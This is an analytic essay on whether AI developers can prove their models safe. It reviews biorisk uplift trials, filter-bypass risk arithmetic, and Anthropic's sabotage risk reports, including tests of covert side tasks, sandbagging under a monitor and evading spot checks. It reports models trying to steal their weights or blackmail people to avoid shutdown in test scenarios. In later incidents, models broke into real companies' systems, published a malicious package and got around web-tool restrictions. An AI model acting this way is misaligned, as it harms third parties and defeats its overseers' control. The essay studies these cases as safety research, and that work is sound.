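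Some of these dangers begin before release. Kierans and colleagues point out that somebody could steal a model from the laboratory, or that a model could escape its developer's control there. A company may also use its most advanced model internally for a long time to speed up its own research, perhaps with broader permissions than any customer would give it and without outside regulators knowing. A system safety engineer could treat the laboratory as one more setting, with its own users, tools and safeguards, but a duty that applies only at release would come too late to cover what happens there.

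Kroll and colleagues reject the idea of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, partly because they think it distracts from how real systems fail. Their objection is weaker when the risk comes from abilities that models already have. The PHP emergency involved people and organisations at every stage, as they would expect, but the models' ability to find flaws was one of its causes.

A model's tendencies may also carry over from one setting to another. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do. For example, a model may be able to explain how to make a weapon but refuse to. Tendencies carry over less reliably than abilities, because a model may behave quite differently once somebody builds an agent on it.

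### Why a model's answers may not predict an agent's actions

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that feeds the model information, gives it tools and memory, and turns its outputs into actions. Many safety tests leave out the scaffold and ask the model what it would do in a described situation. In one test, the model plays a babysitter who must choose between exposing the child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe.

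Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young invent a more realistic case to show what such questions miss. In the test version, a model reads that it works inside an AI company, that the company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and must then say whether it will. A real agent in that position would receive lunch plans, a fire safety policy, office gossip, a list of files and a cheerful email about the new model. Nobody would point out the moral choice. The agent could also do far more than answer yes or no, and each action would change what it saw next. Its scaffold might prompt it to plan, and might store the plans for later.

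In some experiments, models that usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out when acting as agents, even when nobody tried to bypass their safety training. In another experiment, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in tasks where it acted as an agent.

Scaffolds also affect abilities. One raised a model's success rate on a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. Another raised the share of a model's machine-learning solutions that beat the median human from 13.6% to 59.1%. An inability argument based on the bare model can therefore fail if someone writes a better scaffold.

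Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and the question open. Testing complete agents would help, but outsiders build most of the scaffolds for a widely available model, and its developer cannot test scaffolds that do not exist yet.

### One model in four settings

Suppose a developer knows that its model can find serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software. The developer then cannot argue that the model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities. What the developer has to show instead depends on how it releases the model.

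| Setting | Claim the developer would have to support |
|---|---|
| Vetted defenders | The teams will very rarely misuse a flaw or let it leak before a fix is out |
| Public chat | The protections will stop nearly all attackers before they get a usable flaw |
| Autonomous agent | The agent will stay within the systems its user has authorised it to touch |
| Downloadable weights | The added harm will be acceptably small whoever runs the model, however they change it |

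For vetted defenders, most of the evidence would be about people. The developer could present its background checks, the teams' rules for storing the flaws they find, and their record with earlier ones. Good intentions are not enough, since in the PHP case Calif published the video while it was working with the maintainers. Even if a team keeps a flaw completely secret, that may not prevent harm. Greig reports an estimate by the security group Cisco Talos that roughly half of vulnerable PHP systems may never receive a fix.

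Public chat would require evidence about monitoring. Narayanan and Kapoor think that spotting a malicious account afterwards is much easier than judging each request as it arrives, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests together. Suppose the service has 10 million accounts, 100 of which belong to attackers looking for flaws. If monitoring stops 95% of the attackers in time and wrongly flags one honest account in a thousand, five attackers succeed and about 10,000 honest accounts are flagged. Five might be tolerable for minor flaws, but one could be too many for a flaw like those in PHP. The developer would have to justify the 95% figure and show that monitoring can stop attackers before they attack, not just identify them afterwards. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor said there was no reliable evidence of how well such monitoring worked, because developers disclosed so little.

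An autonomous agent could cause harm even when its user is honest. For example, a company might ask it to test a copy of a website, and the agent might attack the live site instead because that is quicker. To check for this, the developer could run the complete agent on realistic tasks. The developer could also put the agent on a network with no route to the live site. Engineers might prove that this barrier holds, but the proof would not apply if a customer connected the same model to a different scaffold and the open internet.

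Models with downloadable weights are the hardest case. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who has them can run it on their own machines. The developer cannot monitor those users, close their accounts or recall the copies, and users can train the model further until it no longer refuses requests. In the example above, monitoring would no longer stop any of the 100 attackers.

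The developer would have two arguments left. It could try to show that the marginal risk is small because attackers can already get equally good help elsewhere. Or it could give defenders the model first and show that they have fixed most of the flaws it can find. OpenAI calls such a head start a "Defender's Window", and Constantin reports that OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access for defenders with few resources. The second argument depends on websites installing the fixes, which many do slowly or not at all. Narayanan and Kapoor say the security community has generally concluded that it is better for everyone to have offensive tools than for only attackers to have them. This supports releasing the weights, but a regulator would still not know how large the remaining risk is.

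The feasibility objection could therefore be false for one way of releasing a model and true for another. If a developer could make the safety case for giving vetted defenders access but not for making the weights downloadable, an affirmative safety duty would restrict how it released the model without banning it.

### What a claim of safety has to name

"This model is safe" is too vague to test. A developer has to specify the system, including the model's version and tools, as well as the safeguards, users, harm and threshold. For the vetted teams, the developer might claim that using this version as a code-auditing agent with no internet connection will cause fewer than one flaw in a hundred to leak before a fix is available. As with the library chatbot, changing the setup would require a new argument.

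A reader of *systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, a post on the Alignment Forum, questioned whether safety depends on having a stated standard. The reader said a metal rod in a car is equally safe whether or not a safety standard for such rods exists, though using the rod without a standard would be foolish. The standard matters to a developer who has to demonstrate safety because it determines what evidence would be enough.

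Ordinary record-keeping could test a threshold of one leak per hundred flaws. By the rule of three, 300 flaws handled without a leak would support, with 95% confidence, a leak rate no higher than that, as long as later flaws and teams resembled the earlier ones. Nobody could compile such a record for a model whose weights have been downloaded, because attackers who run it on their own machines do not report what they find.

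## Biological weapons, the harm with the most developed tests

Some defenders of an affirmative safety duty would apply it only to harms for which developers can already produce good evidence. Biological weapons are the best test case for this narrower duty because experts can grade a model's answers about laboratory work, and researchers can compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. If the duty fails for biological weapons, it will probably also fail for harms with weaker tests.

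These tests try to measure uplift, or how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with a stated baseline. The baseline matters because a determined person can already learn a lot from textbooks and videos.

### How an inability argument works

Until 2025, developers generally argued that their models did not know enough biology to be dangerous. An inability argument of this sort has five steps, shown here with invented numbers:

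1. The developer describes a threat scenario, including who the attacker is and what they can already do. It might be someone with a basic science education who wants to produce a known pathogen.
2. Nobody can safely or legally act out that scenario, so the developer chooses proxy tasks, which are harmless exercises that need some of the same skills.
3. Experts attempt the same tasks to provide a baseline. Suppose they answer 40% of a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions correctly.
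4. The developer sets a threshold, the score at which it will stop claiming that the model is incapable. It could use the experts' 40%.
5. It then subtracts a safety margin, because testers may not get the model's best work out of it and later users may do better. With a margin of 10 points, the model has to score below 30%.

If the model scores 20%, the developer can argue that an attacker relying on it would get stuck, since the real work is harder than the questions. But the low score is weak evidence of safety if the attacker doesn't need the skill that the questions test, or can hire somebody who has it.

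A high score on the proxy tasks doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because a model can answer questions well and still be of little use to a beginner at a laboratory bench. But the developer can no longer use those tasks to argue that the model is safe because it lacks the ability to help. The developer can look for harder tasks or drop that argument.

Some safety engineers object to the whole approach. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) say that AI developers tend to present a system as safe because they cannot find problems with it at release. The three argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because no plane crashed in testing. An AI developer could make a comparable decision by changing the training so that the model acquires less of the dangerous knowledge. A low score would then be more convincing,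 because the developer could explain it.

### The precautionary releases of 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic's policy sorted its protections into AI Safety Levels. The third, ASL-3, was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That month the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2, according to the models' system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks.

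Anthropic had not found that Opus 4 could help somebody build a biological weapon. According to a summary of the system card's biological weapons section, the evidence included knowledge questions, long virology tasks, experts' attempts to get dangerous help, and trials of how much the model helped people to plan. Opus 4 did well enough that Anthropic could not dismiss the danger, and Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote its conclusion that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Anthropic later called the decision precautionary and said it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic scientific training. It could still rule this out for Sonnet 4, based on a trial in which people drafted a plan for acquiring a weapon. Outsiders had few details of that trial and did not know why Anthropic had chosen its threshold.

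OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 for ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks by itself. The company treated it as having High capability in biology, a level that calls for extra protections, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. A month later, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reported that the model's biology abilities "significantly exceed human expert baselines", which leaves no safety margin if expert performance is the threshold.

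Smaller models have since reached the same point. TokenFeed's *OpenAI's fastest model is now a biosecurity concern* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant was the first of OpenAI's quick, lightweight models to get the High label in biology. Anthropic, however, still made an inability argument for Claude Sonnet 5. In the system card, Anthropic judged that the model would give limited help to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons, but said it was uncertain how much the model might speed up experts.

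If the law in May 2025 had required Anthropic to show that Opus 4 could not significantly help a novice, Anthropic could not have released the model, even though nobody had shown it to be dangerous. The feasibility objection to such a requirement would have been correct about Opus 4 but wrong about Sonnet 4, which came out the same day.

### Novices in a laboratory

The best public evidence on whether such models help novices came the following year. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people from the Boston area with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory. All of them could use the internet. A random half could also use AI models, while for the rest the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of.

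Participants received safety training and a set of goals, but no protocols or instruction in using the equipment. They had to choose their own supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant items. Together, the five tasks represented building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure, fixed in advance, was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The staff who graded the samples did not know who had used AI.

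| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 0.025 |

The P value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this favourable to AI if the models made no difference. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

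The result for the central tasks is weak evidence that the models were harmless, because only nine people finished. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

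The researchers also pooled the results from all five tasks, in an analysis they had not planned beforehand. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval (the range with a 95% chance of containing the true value, given the analysis) of 0.74 to 2.62. Other measures also pointed to a modest benefit. More people in the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and the group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

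A trial six times as large, with about 460 people in each group, would have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling if the models gave no help, according to the usual formula for comparing two rates. This would be expensive, but a large developer could pay for it.

Computer-based tests have found much larger gains from AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices worked through eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores.

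The two trials measured different things, so the gap between 4.16 and 1.42 doesn't show exactly how much is lost in moving from computer tasks to lab work. But there are good reasons to expect a gap. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not spot a wrong answer or know what to ask next. On the DNA task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

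The laboratory result could also understate what the models make possible. Zhang found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. People may get better at using the models with practice, but Hong and colleagues found that heavier users of AI were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

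The participants started with Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 models and several OpenAI models, including o3, all without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The trial thus included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released under stricter safeguards as a precaution, but it could not rule out that the models doubled participants' success rate. The researchers added GPT-5 partway through and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. They published their results in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, and warn against using them to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

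### From inability to safeguards

Once a developer can no longer claim that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, it has to argue instead that its safeguards prevent misuse. For example, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the company's newest models, Fable and Mythos, as the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and anyone can use it. Organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

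The main protection is usually a filter, a separate program that detects and blocks dangerous requests or answers. A developer has to show that the filter recognises the dangerous subjects and that it still works when people try to get around it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) addresses these in separate parts.

Filters also stop harmless requests. When Claude Fable 5's filter flagged a biology question, the system switched to a less capable model, and this could happen to somebody asking about a lab result. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 2026) announced a change that had reduced these switches by about 85% in testing. This was good for doctors and students, but after any such change a developer needs new evidence that the filter still catches dangerous requests.

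To test resistance, a developer can pay a red team to look for a bypass and record how long it takes. It can also measure how quickly its staff notice a bypass and repair it. A simple model shows how these figures could feed into an estimate of risk. Suppose an attacker needs T days to find a bypass and can use it for R days before the developer repairs it, and then has to start again. The share of the time in which the attacker has dangerous help is

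R / (T + R)

With 20 days to find a bypass and 5 days to repair it, the share is 5/25, or 20%. Now suppose that N people a year try to make a weapon, that each has a chance p of succeeding without AI, and that unrestricted use of the model would multiply this chance by u. If the benefit grows in proportion to the time with access, the risk that the model adds each year is roughly

N × p × (u − 1) × R / (T + R)

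In an invented example, people make 50 attempts a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI, and a model would double that chance. The model would add a risk of 1 in 200 a year without protections, or 1 in 1,000 with the protections above. *Affirmative safety* gives an illustrative threshold of 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons. If that figure is per year, the developer would have to repair each bypass within about an hour to meet it.

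The evidence for these inputs is very uneven. Red-teaming gives an estimate of T, and the developer's records give an estimate of R for the bypasses the developer noticed. Trials such as that of Hong and colleagues help estimate u, although success at one laboratory task falls far short of making a weapon. Estimates of N and p are mostly guesswork, and if either is wrong by a factor of ten, so is the answer. A developer could show that its protections cut the added risk by 80% much more credibly than it could show that the remaining risk is 1 in 1,000.

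Even the claim that attackers would have access only a fifth of the time depends on assumptions they can break. If somebody publishes a bypass and others can start using it within a day, that share rises from 20% to 83%. If an attacker needs only one afternoon of help, a repair that takes five days comes too late. If somebody steals the model's weights, the filters no longer apply.

Monitoring can catch people whom the filters miss. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. This case doesn't show what proportion of suspicious users monitoring catches. It also involved scientists, and trials with novices are weak evidence of how much a model helps someone who already has laboratory skills.

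### A higher threshold for the newest models

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, covers models that could help people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons, and the company already treats several of its models as having reached it. The higher one, CB-2, covers models that could replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team would need to make a new kind of weapon. The inability argument therefore now applies to this second, harder task.

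It has also become harder to check. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment posted on LessWrong, agrees with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.1 probably did not reach CB-2. But it finds that the decision depended heavily on the subjective judgements of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of these risks, though it had let outsiders examine a version of the model for some other dangers. The reviewers also knew of no new automated test for CB-2 since May 2026. They estimated that human participants in one existing test had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may have been too low.

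Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the model's system card on teams that used it to work on two substitute scenarios. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

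Mowshowitz agrees that the model had not reached CB-2 but wants to know what score would have meant that it had. The lack of a stated score is a serious gap, because everyone should know in advance which result would count against the developer. Without a threshold, the developer decides after seeing the results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had also revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in August. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but a regulator would want to approve such a change before the next model's results came in.

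Google's assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in its Gemini 4 Argon report includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. If a model can recognise a test and do badly on purpose, a low score is no longer good evidence of inability, so developers also have to show that the model performed as well as it could.

### Whether to limit the duty to named harms

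The case for a narrow duty is stronger than it might seem given the trouble with thresholds. The laboratory trial tested a specific claim against a baseline, and its result could have been bad for the developers. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the central tasks, and the trial showed that both figures were far too high.

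A regulator could turn such a trial into a workable requirement. Suppose the law had required developers to show, with 95% confidence, that a model would less than triple a novice's chance of succeeding at a typical laboratory task. On the pooled analysis, the mid-2025 models would have passed as a group, since the upper limit was 2.62. They would have failed a requirement of less than a doubling. Developers can show this version of X, and it is not trivial, but the regulator would still have to decide how much uplift is tolerable and should fix the method of analysis beforehand.

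Its main weakness is how long it takes. The participants worked for eight weeks, and recruitment and analysis take longer. A developer that releases a new model every few months would have to wait for each result or rely on an old one. A compulsory wait would slow releases without stopping them, and whether that is acceptable depends on the size of the danger. Relying on an old result is harder to defend, because a better model may get novices past the obstacle that stopped them in the previous trial.

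The choice of proxy is also a problem. The models look far more helpful in Zhang's figures than in the laboratory results. Hong and colleagues left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and did not require participants to combine the tasks into one continuous process. A developer could pass a test that omits the step where its model helps most. A narrow duty with a poorly chosen test could easily produce what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", in which safety cases become a bureaucratic exercise.

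Developers also leave some harms untested. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) names four areas in which early research suggested that severe risks were most likely, along with an exploratory approach to misalignment. One of the four is harmful manipulation, for which Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a critical capability level only in September 2025, more than a year after publishing the first version of its framework. xAI did not evaluate Grok 4's radiological or nuclear abilities. Both companies' priorities may be sensible, but a model that passes all their tests can be called safe only with respect to the harms they chose to test.

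A law could reduce this problem by requiring developers to look for new harms and letting regulators add to the list. But regulators would tend to add harms that somebody already knows how to test, and these may not be the most serious ones.

### Cyberattacks and loss of control

A model's ability to carry out cyberattacks is easier to test than its ability to help with biological weapons. A tester can give the model a copy of a program and see whether its attack works, without recruiting novices or renting a laboratory. The test can also confirm a danger, rather than only fail to rule one out. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a new model, using much the same reasoning as Anthropic had used for Opus 4. When it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI made the stronger claim that this was its first model to reach the Critical level (OpenAI, 2026).

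The threshold is still partly a matter of judgement. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model can reach Critical by finding previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and developing working attacks on them, all without human help. Testers can count working attacks, but someone has to decide how many systems count as "many" and which ones count as "hardened".

Safeguards against cyberattacks are probably harder to demonstrate than safeguards against biological weapons. Few people need detailed help with a dangerous pathogen, and a developer can ask those who do to apply for access. Far more people have a good reason to look for software flaws. Anthropic lets users of Claude Fable 5.1 search source code for these flaws, which Fable 5's safeguards had blocked. A filter that allows this work will also help some attackers.

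Loss of control is much less testable than either. Researchers cannot compare attackers who have a model with attackers who don't, because the danger comes from the model itself. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic calls severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment "very unlikely", partly because of its experience with earlier models. It also lists as a limitation of the report that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. A duty limited to harms with good tests would therefore leave out loss of control, for which *Affirmative safety* proposed the same strict threshold as for biological weapons.

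## Company reports on whether a model might act against its developers

Loss of control is much harder to test for than help with weapons, but Anthropic has repeatedly argued in reports that its models are unlikely to cause it. These reports cover sabotage risk, the chance that a model's own misaligned actions contribute to a catastrophe. For example, a model might corrupt safety research or plant a hidden weakness in the company's code. The reports exclude harm that people deliberately cause with a model's help.

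Anthropic (2025) began with a pilot report on Claude Opus 4. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), written by the project's leader, describes six months of analysis that drew on information from hundreds of people and filled 60 pages. Anthropic finished the report in October 2025, five months after releasing the model, but an affirmative safety duty would have required it to finish before release. The company treated the pilot as practice because it had already judged Opus 4 too weak to need such a report under its own policy.

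### What the pilot report claimed

Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 was too unreliable to carry out a complicated plan. The model often made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes of independent work, and it sometimes got simple sums wrong or called software functions that did not exist. Even a model with a 95% chance of completing each step of a 20-step plan would complete the whole plan only about 36% of the time, and a saboteur would also have to stay hidden throughout. A model might fake incompetence, but Anthropic thought this very unlikely because it had trained Opus 4 hard to be reliable and the model fitted a pattern of gradual improvement from earlier ones.

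Anthropic also claimed that Opus 4 could not reliably hide what it was doing on complex tasks, even when told to. Three experiments supported this:

- In SHADE-Arena, researchers gave the model a harmless main task and a harmful side task, which it had to complete without getting caught. When Opus 4 reasoned in writing before acting, it could not keep from mentioning the side task.
- In another test, the model had to do machine-learning research badly on purpose while a weaker model watched. Generally, either the sabotage was obvious often enough for the monitor to catch it or the work was perfectly adequate.
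- The last test measured whether the model could misbehave rarely enough to escape spot checks. In the conditions most like real use, it did extremely poorly.

Anthropic conceded that the model might have performed noticeably better with better prompting. These arguments, like those about biological weapons, rely on the model's inability to cause harm, so they stop working once models improve enough. Bowman says current models can already "do a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitors them.

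The report claimed that Opus 4 was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next. Before release, Anthropic had run well over a dozen kinds of test, and its testers had spent hundreds of hours with the model. In extreme invented scenarios, Opus 4 sometimes tried to steal its own weights or to blackmail people who seemed about to shut it down. Anthropic did not take this as a sign of a hidden plan, because the model nearly always described openly what it was doing and did not seem to behave this way in ordinary use.

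For monitoring, the company relied on staff reports of odd behaviour, software that scanned most internal use of its coding tool, and reviews of new code by people and programs. It considered none of these strong on its own, but said that together they would probably expose a model that attempted sabotage many times. The report is less reassuring about a model that could do its damage in a single action.

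Anthropic then examined nine routes to catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of later models or sabotaging decisions inside a government. It was least able to rule out a model leaking company secrets, which was also the route furthest from direct catastrophic harm. It concluded that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible". It did not think anyone understood the routes well enough to agree on a probability, so a regulator could not have compared this conclusion with a threshold such as 1 in 100,000.

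### What outside reviewers could check

Anthropic asked METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models, to review its pilot sabotage risk report. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other material, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

METR found a weakness in the evidence that Opus 4 could not hide its actions. Much of that evidence came from reading the model's written reasoning, which is less informative if training has taught a model to keep harmful thoughts out of it, as training probably had to some degree. Anthropic acknowledges that there were internal miscommunications about this, which came to light only when METR asked, and that METR's work sped up changes in its practices.

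METR, an outside reviewer, had therefore found a weakness that Anthropic had not properly understood in its own evidence. But METR depended on Anthropic's cooperation, and it has said its practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

Later reviews varied a lot in depth. When Anthropic published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, METR (2026) read five passages that the company had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the company's August 2026 report, and called their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

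METR had much better access when it reviewed another section of the August report, on AI models that speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This disagreement would matter more under a law, because crossing a threshold could bring new obligations even if everyone agreed that the present risk was low.

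### Eight claims about newer models

Anthropic changed its argument as its models became more capable. In February 2026, its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 included a separate claim that the model could not undermine the company's tests of its alignment. In April, the *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview looked at skills a saboteur would need, such as keeping secrets and reasoning without putting it into words.

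The August 2026 report makes eight claims, mainly about Claude Mythos 5 and a second model. It distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour generally, from context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in certain situations.

| Subject of the claim | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|
| Strong abilities to act covertly | Unlikely |
| Harm from misalignment the company knows about | Low |
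| Severe, pervasive misalignment it does not know about | Very unlikely |
| Harm from severe, context-dependent misalignment it does not know about | Low |
| Protections stopping a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
| Protections stopping a catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| Its analysis of the possible threats | Sufficient |
| Risk from misalignment that somebody engineers deliberately | Low |

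Anthropic judges severe, pervasive misalignment to be very unlikely. This judgement is especially important because the company has the least confidence in its protections against that kind of misalignment. It bases the judgement on its experience of earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, an examination of the training it actually used, and tests of the finished models. Anthropic rates each line of evidence separately. None supports a rating stronger than "unlikely", and two support only "somewhat unlikely".

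Four modest reassurances can together provide strong reassurance if they would fail for different reasons. But if a model behaved well whenever it seemed to be observed, the tests of the finished model would be misleading, and the company's experience with earlier models might be misleading for the same reason. Backup programs in aircraft have a similar weakness when they all fail on the same difficult input.

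The basic structure of the argument can be written as a product. For each kind of misalignment,

risk ≈ (chance the model has it) × (chance it would then attempt a catastrophe) × (chance the protections fail)

Anthropic gives its ratings in words, so the percentages here are invented. If the three chances are 2%, 10% and 40%, multiplying them gives a risk of 0.08%, or 1 in 1,250. *Affirmative safety* suggests a threshold of 1 in 100,000 for widespread loss of control. To meet that threshold with the other two chances unchanged, the developer would have to show that the chance of misalignment was 1 in 4,000, not 1 in 50. Misalignment could reasonably be called very unlikely at either figure, and it is hard to see what current test could distinguish between them.

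The argument also depends on the company following its own procedures. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes several lapses that Anthropic disclosed in August. The company had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and, in one instance, had left unrestricted agents unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. It had also put considerable grading pressure on models' written reasoning, a kind of problem METR had raised in its questions a year earlier.

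### Other developers' arguments

Google DeepMind has published another, narrower inability argument about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong and colleagues (2025) describe five tests of whether a model can reason its way around oversight and 11 of whether it understands its own situation. They argue that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming. None of the models they tested did well enough to concern them.

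One source of outside evidence about OpenAI's models is a pre-deployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) lists among its publications. An outside test can reveal a problem, but it cannot replace an argument from the developer that critics can examine claim by claim.

### Incidents the audits did not predict

In the summer and autumn of 2026, Anthropic disclosed model behaviour that bears directly on its earlier assurances. On 30 July it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve a secret from a practice target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

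Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, whereas Opus 4 had become unreliable after tens of minutes. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which people install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning regularly referred to the internet as a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers returned to points in the Mythos 5 run, edited the evidence the model saw and let it continue. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

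The company now attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuit of a task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing. It also says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were.

Anthropic's audits before release had not indicated misalignment this severe, and the company was slow to find out what had happened. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a fourth incident from January 2026, which staff discovered in August while gathering records for METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic did not know about it when it published its February argument about Opus 4.6, nor did METR when it reviewed that argument. The finished model may well have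 behaved better than the early version, but both organisations would have wanted this evidence.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported a separate case on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 exceeded the intended scope of a test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so an accidental connection cannot explain these results.

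Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the earlier incidents.

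Anthropic briefed the White House on the cases involving government websites and notified each agency. The company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

None of this shows that a model was secretly working against Anthropic. In the four incidents from its own tests, the company found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide what they had done. It thinks similar incidents are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack and the released models have extra safeguards. The incidents therefore don't refute the claim that the models have no persistent dangerous goals, but they cast more doubt on the claim that audits and monitoring would reveal a serious problem in time.

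Anthropic has since strengthened its monitoring. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new system that detects attempts to escape a test environment as they happen, blocks them and alerts a person. When Anthropic checked its monitors against the earlier incidents, the new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Another set, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most serious incident, the one involving Mythos 5.

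The company also changed its overall rating. Its September *System card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 puts the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low rather than very low", because the incidents had made the company less certain. Anthropic released the model anyway. A law requiring developers to show a very low risk would have prevented the release if the regulator had accepted the company's rating. According to Mowshowitz, the November system card for Mythos 5.2 presented its assessment as an update to the existing one.

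### When a model can recognise a test

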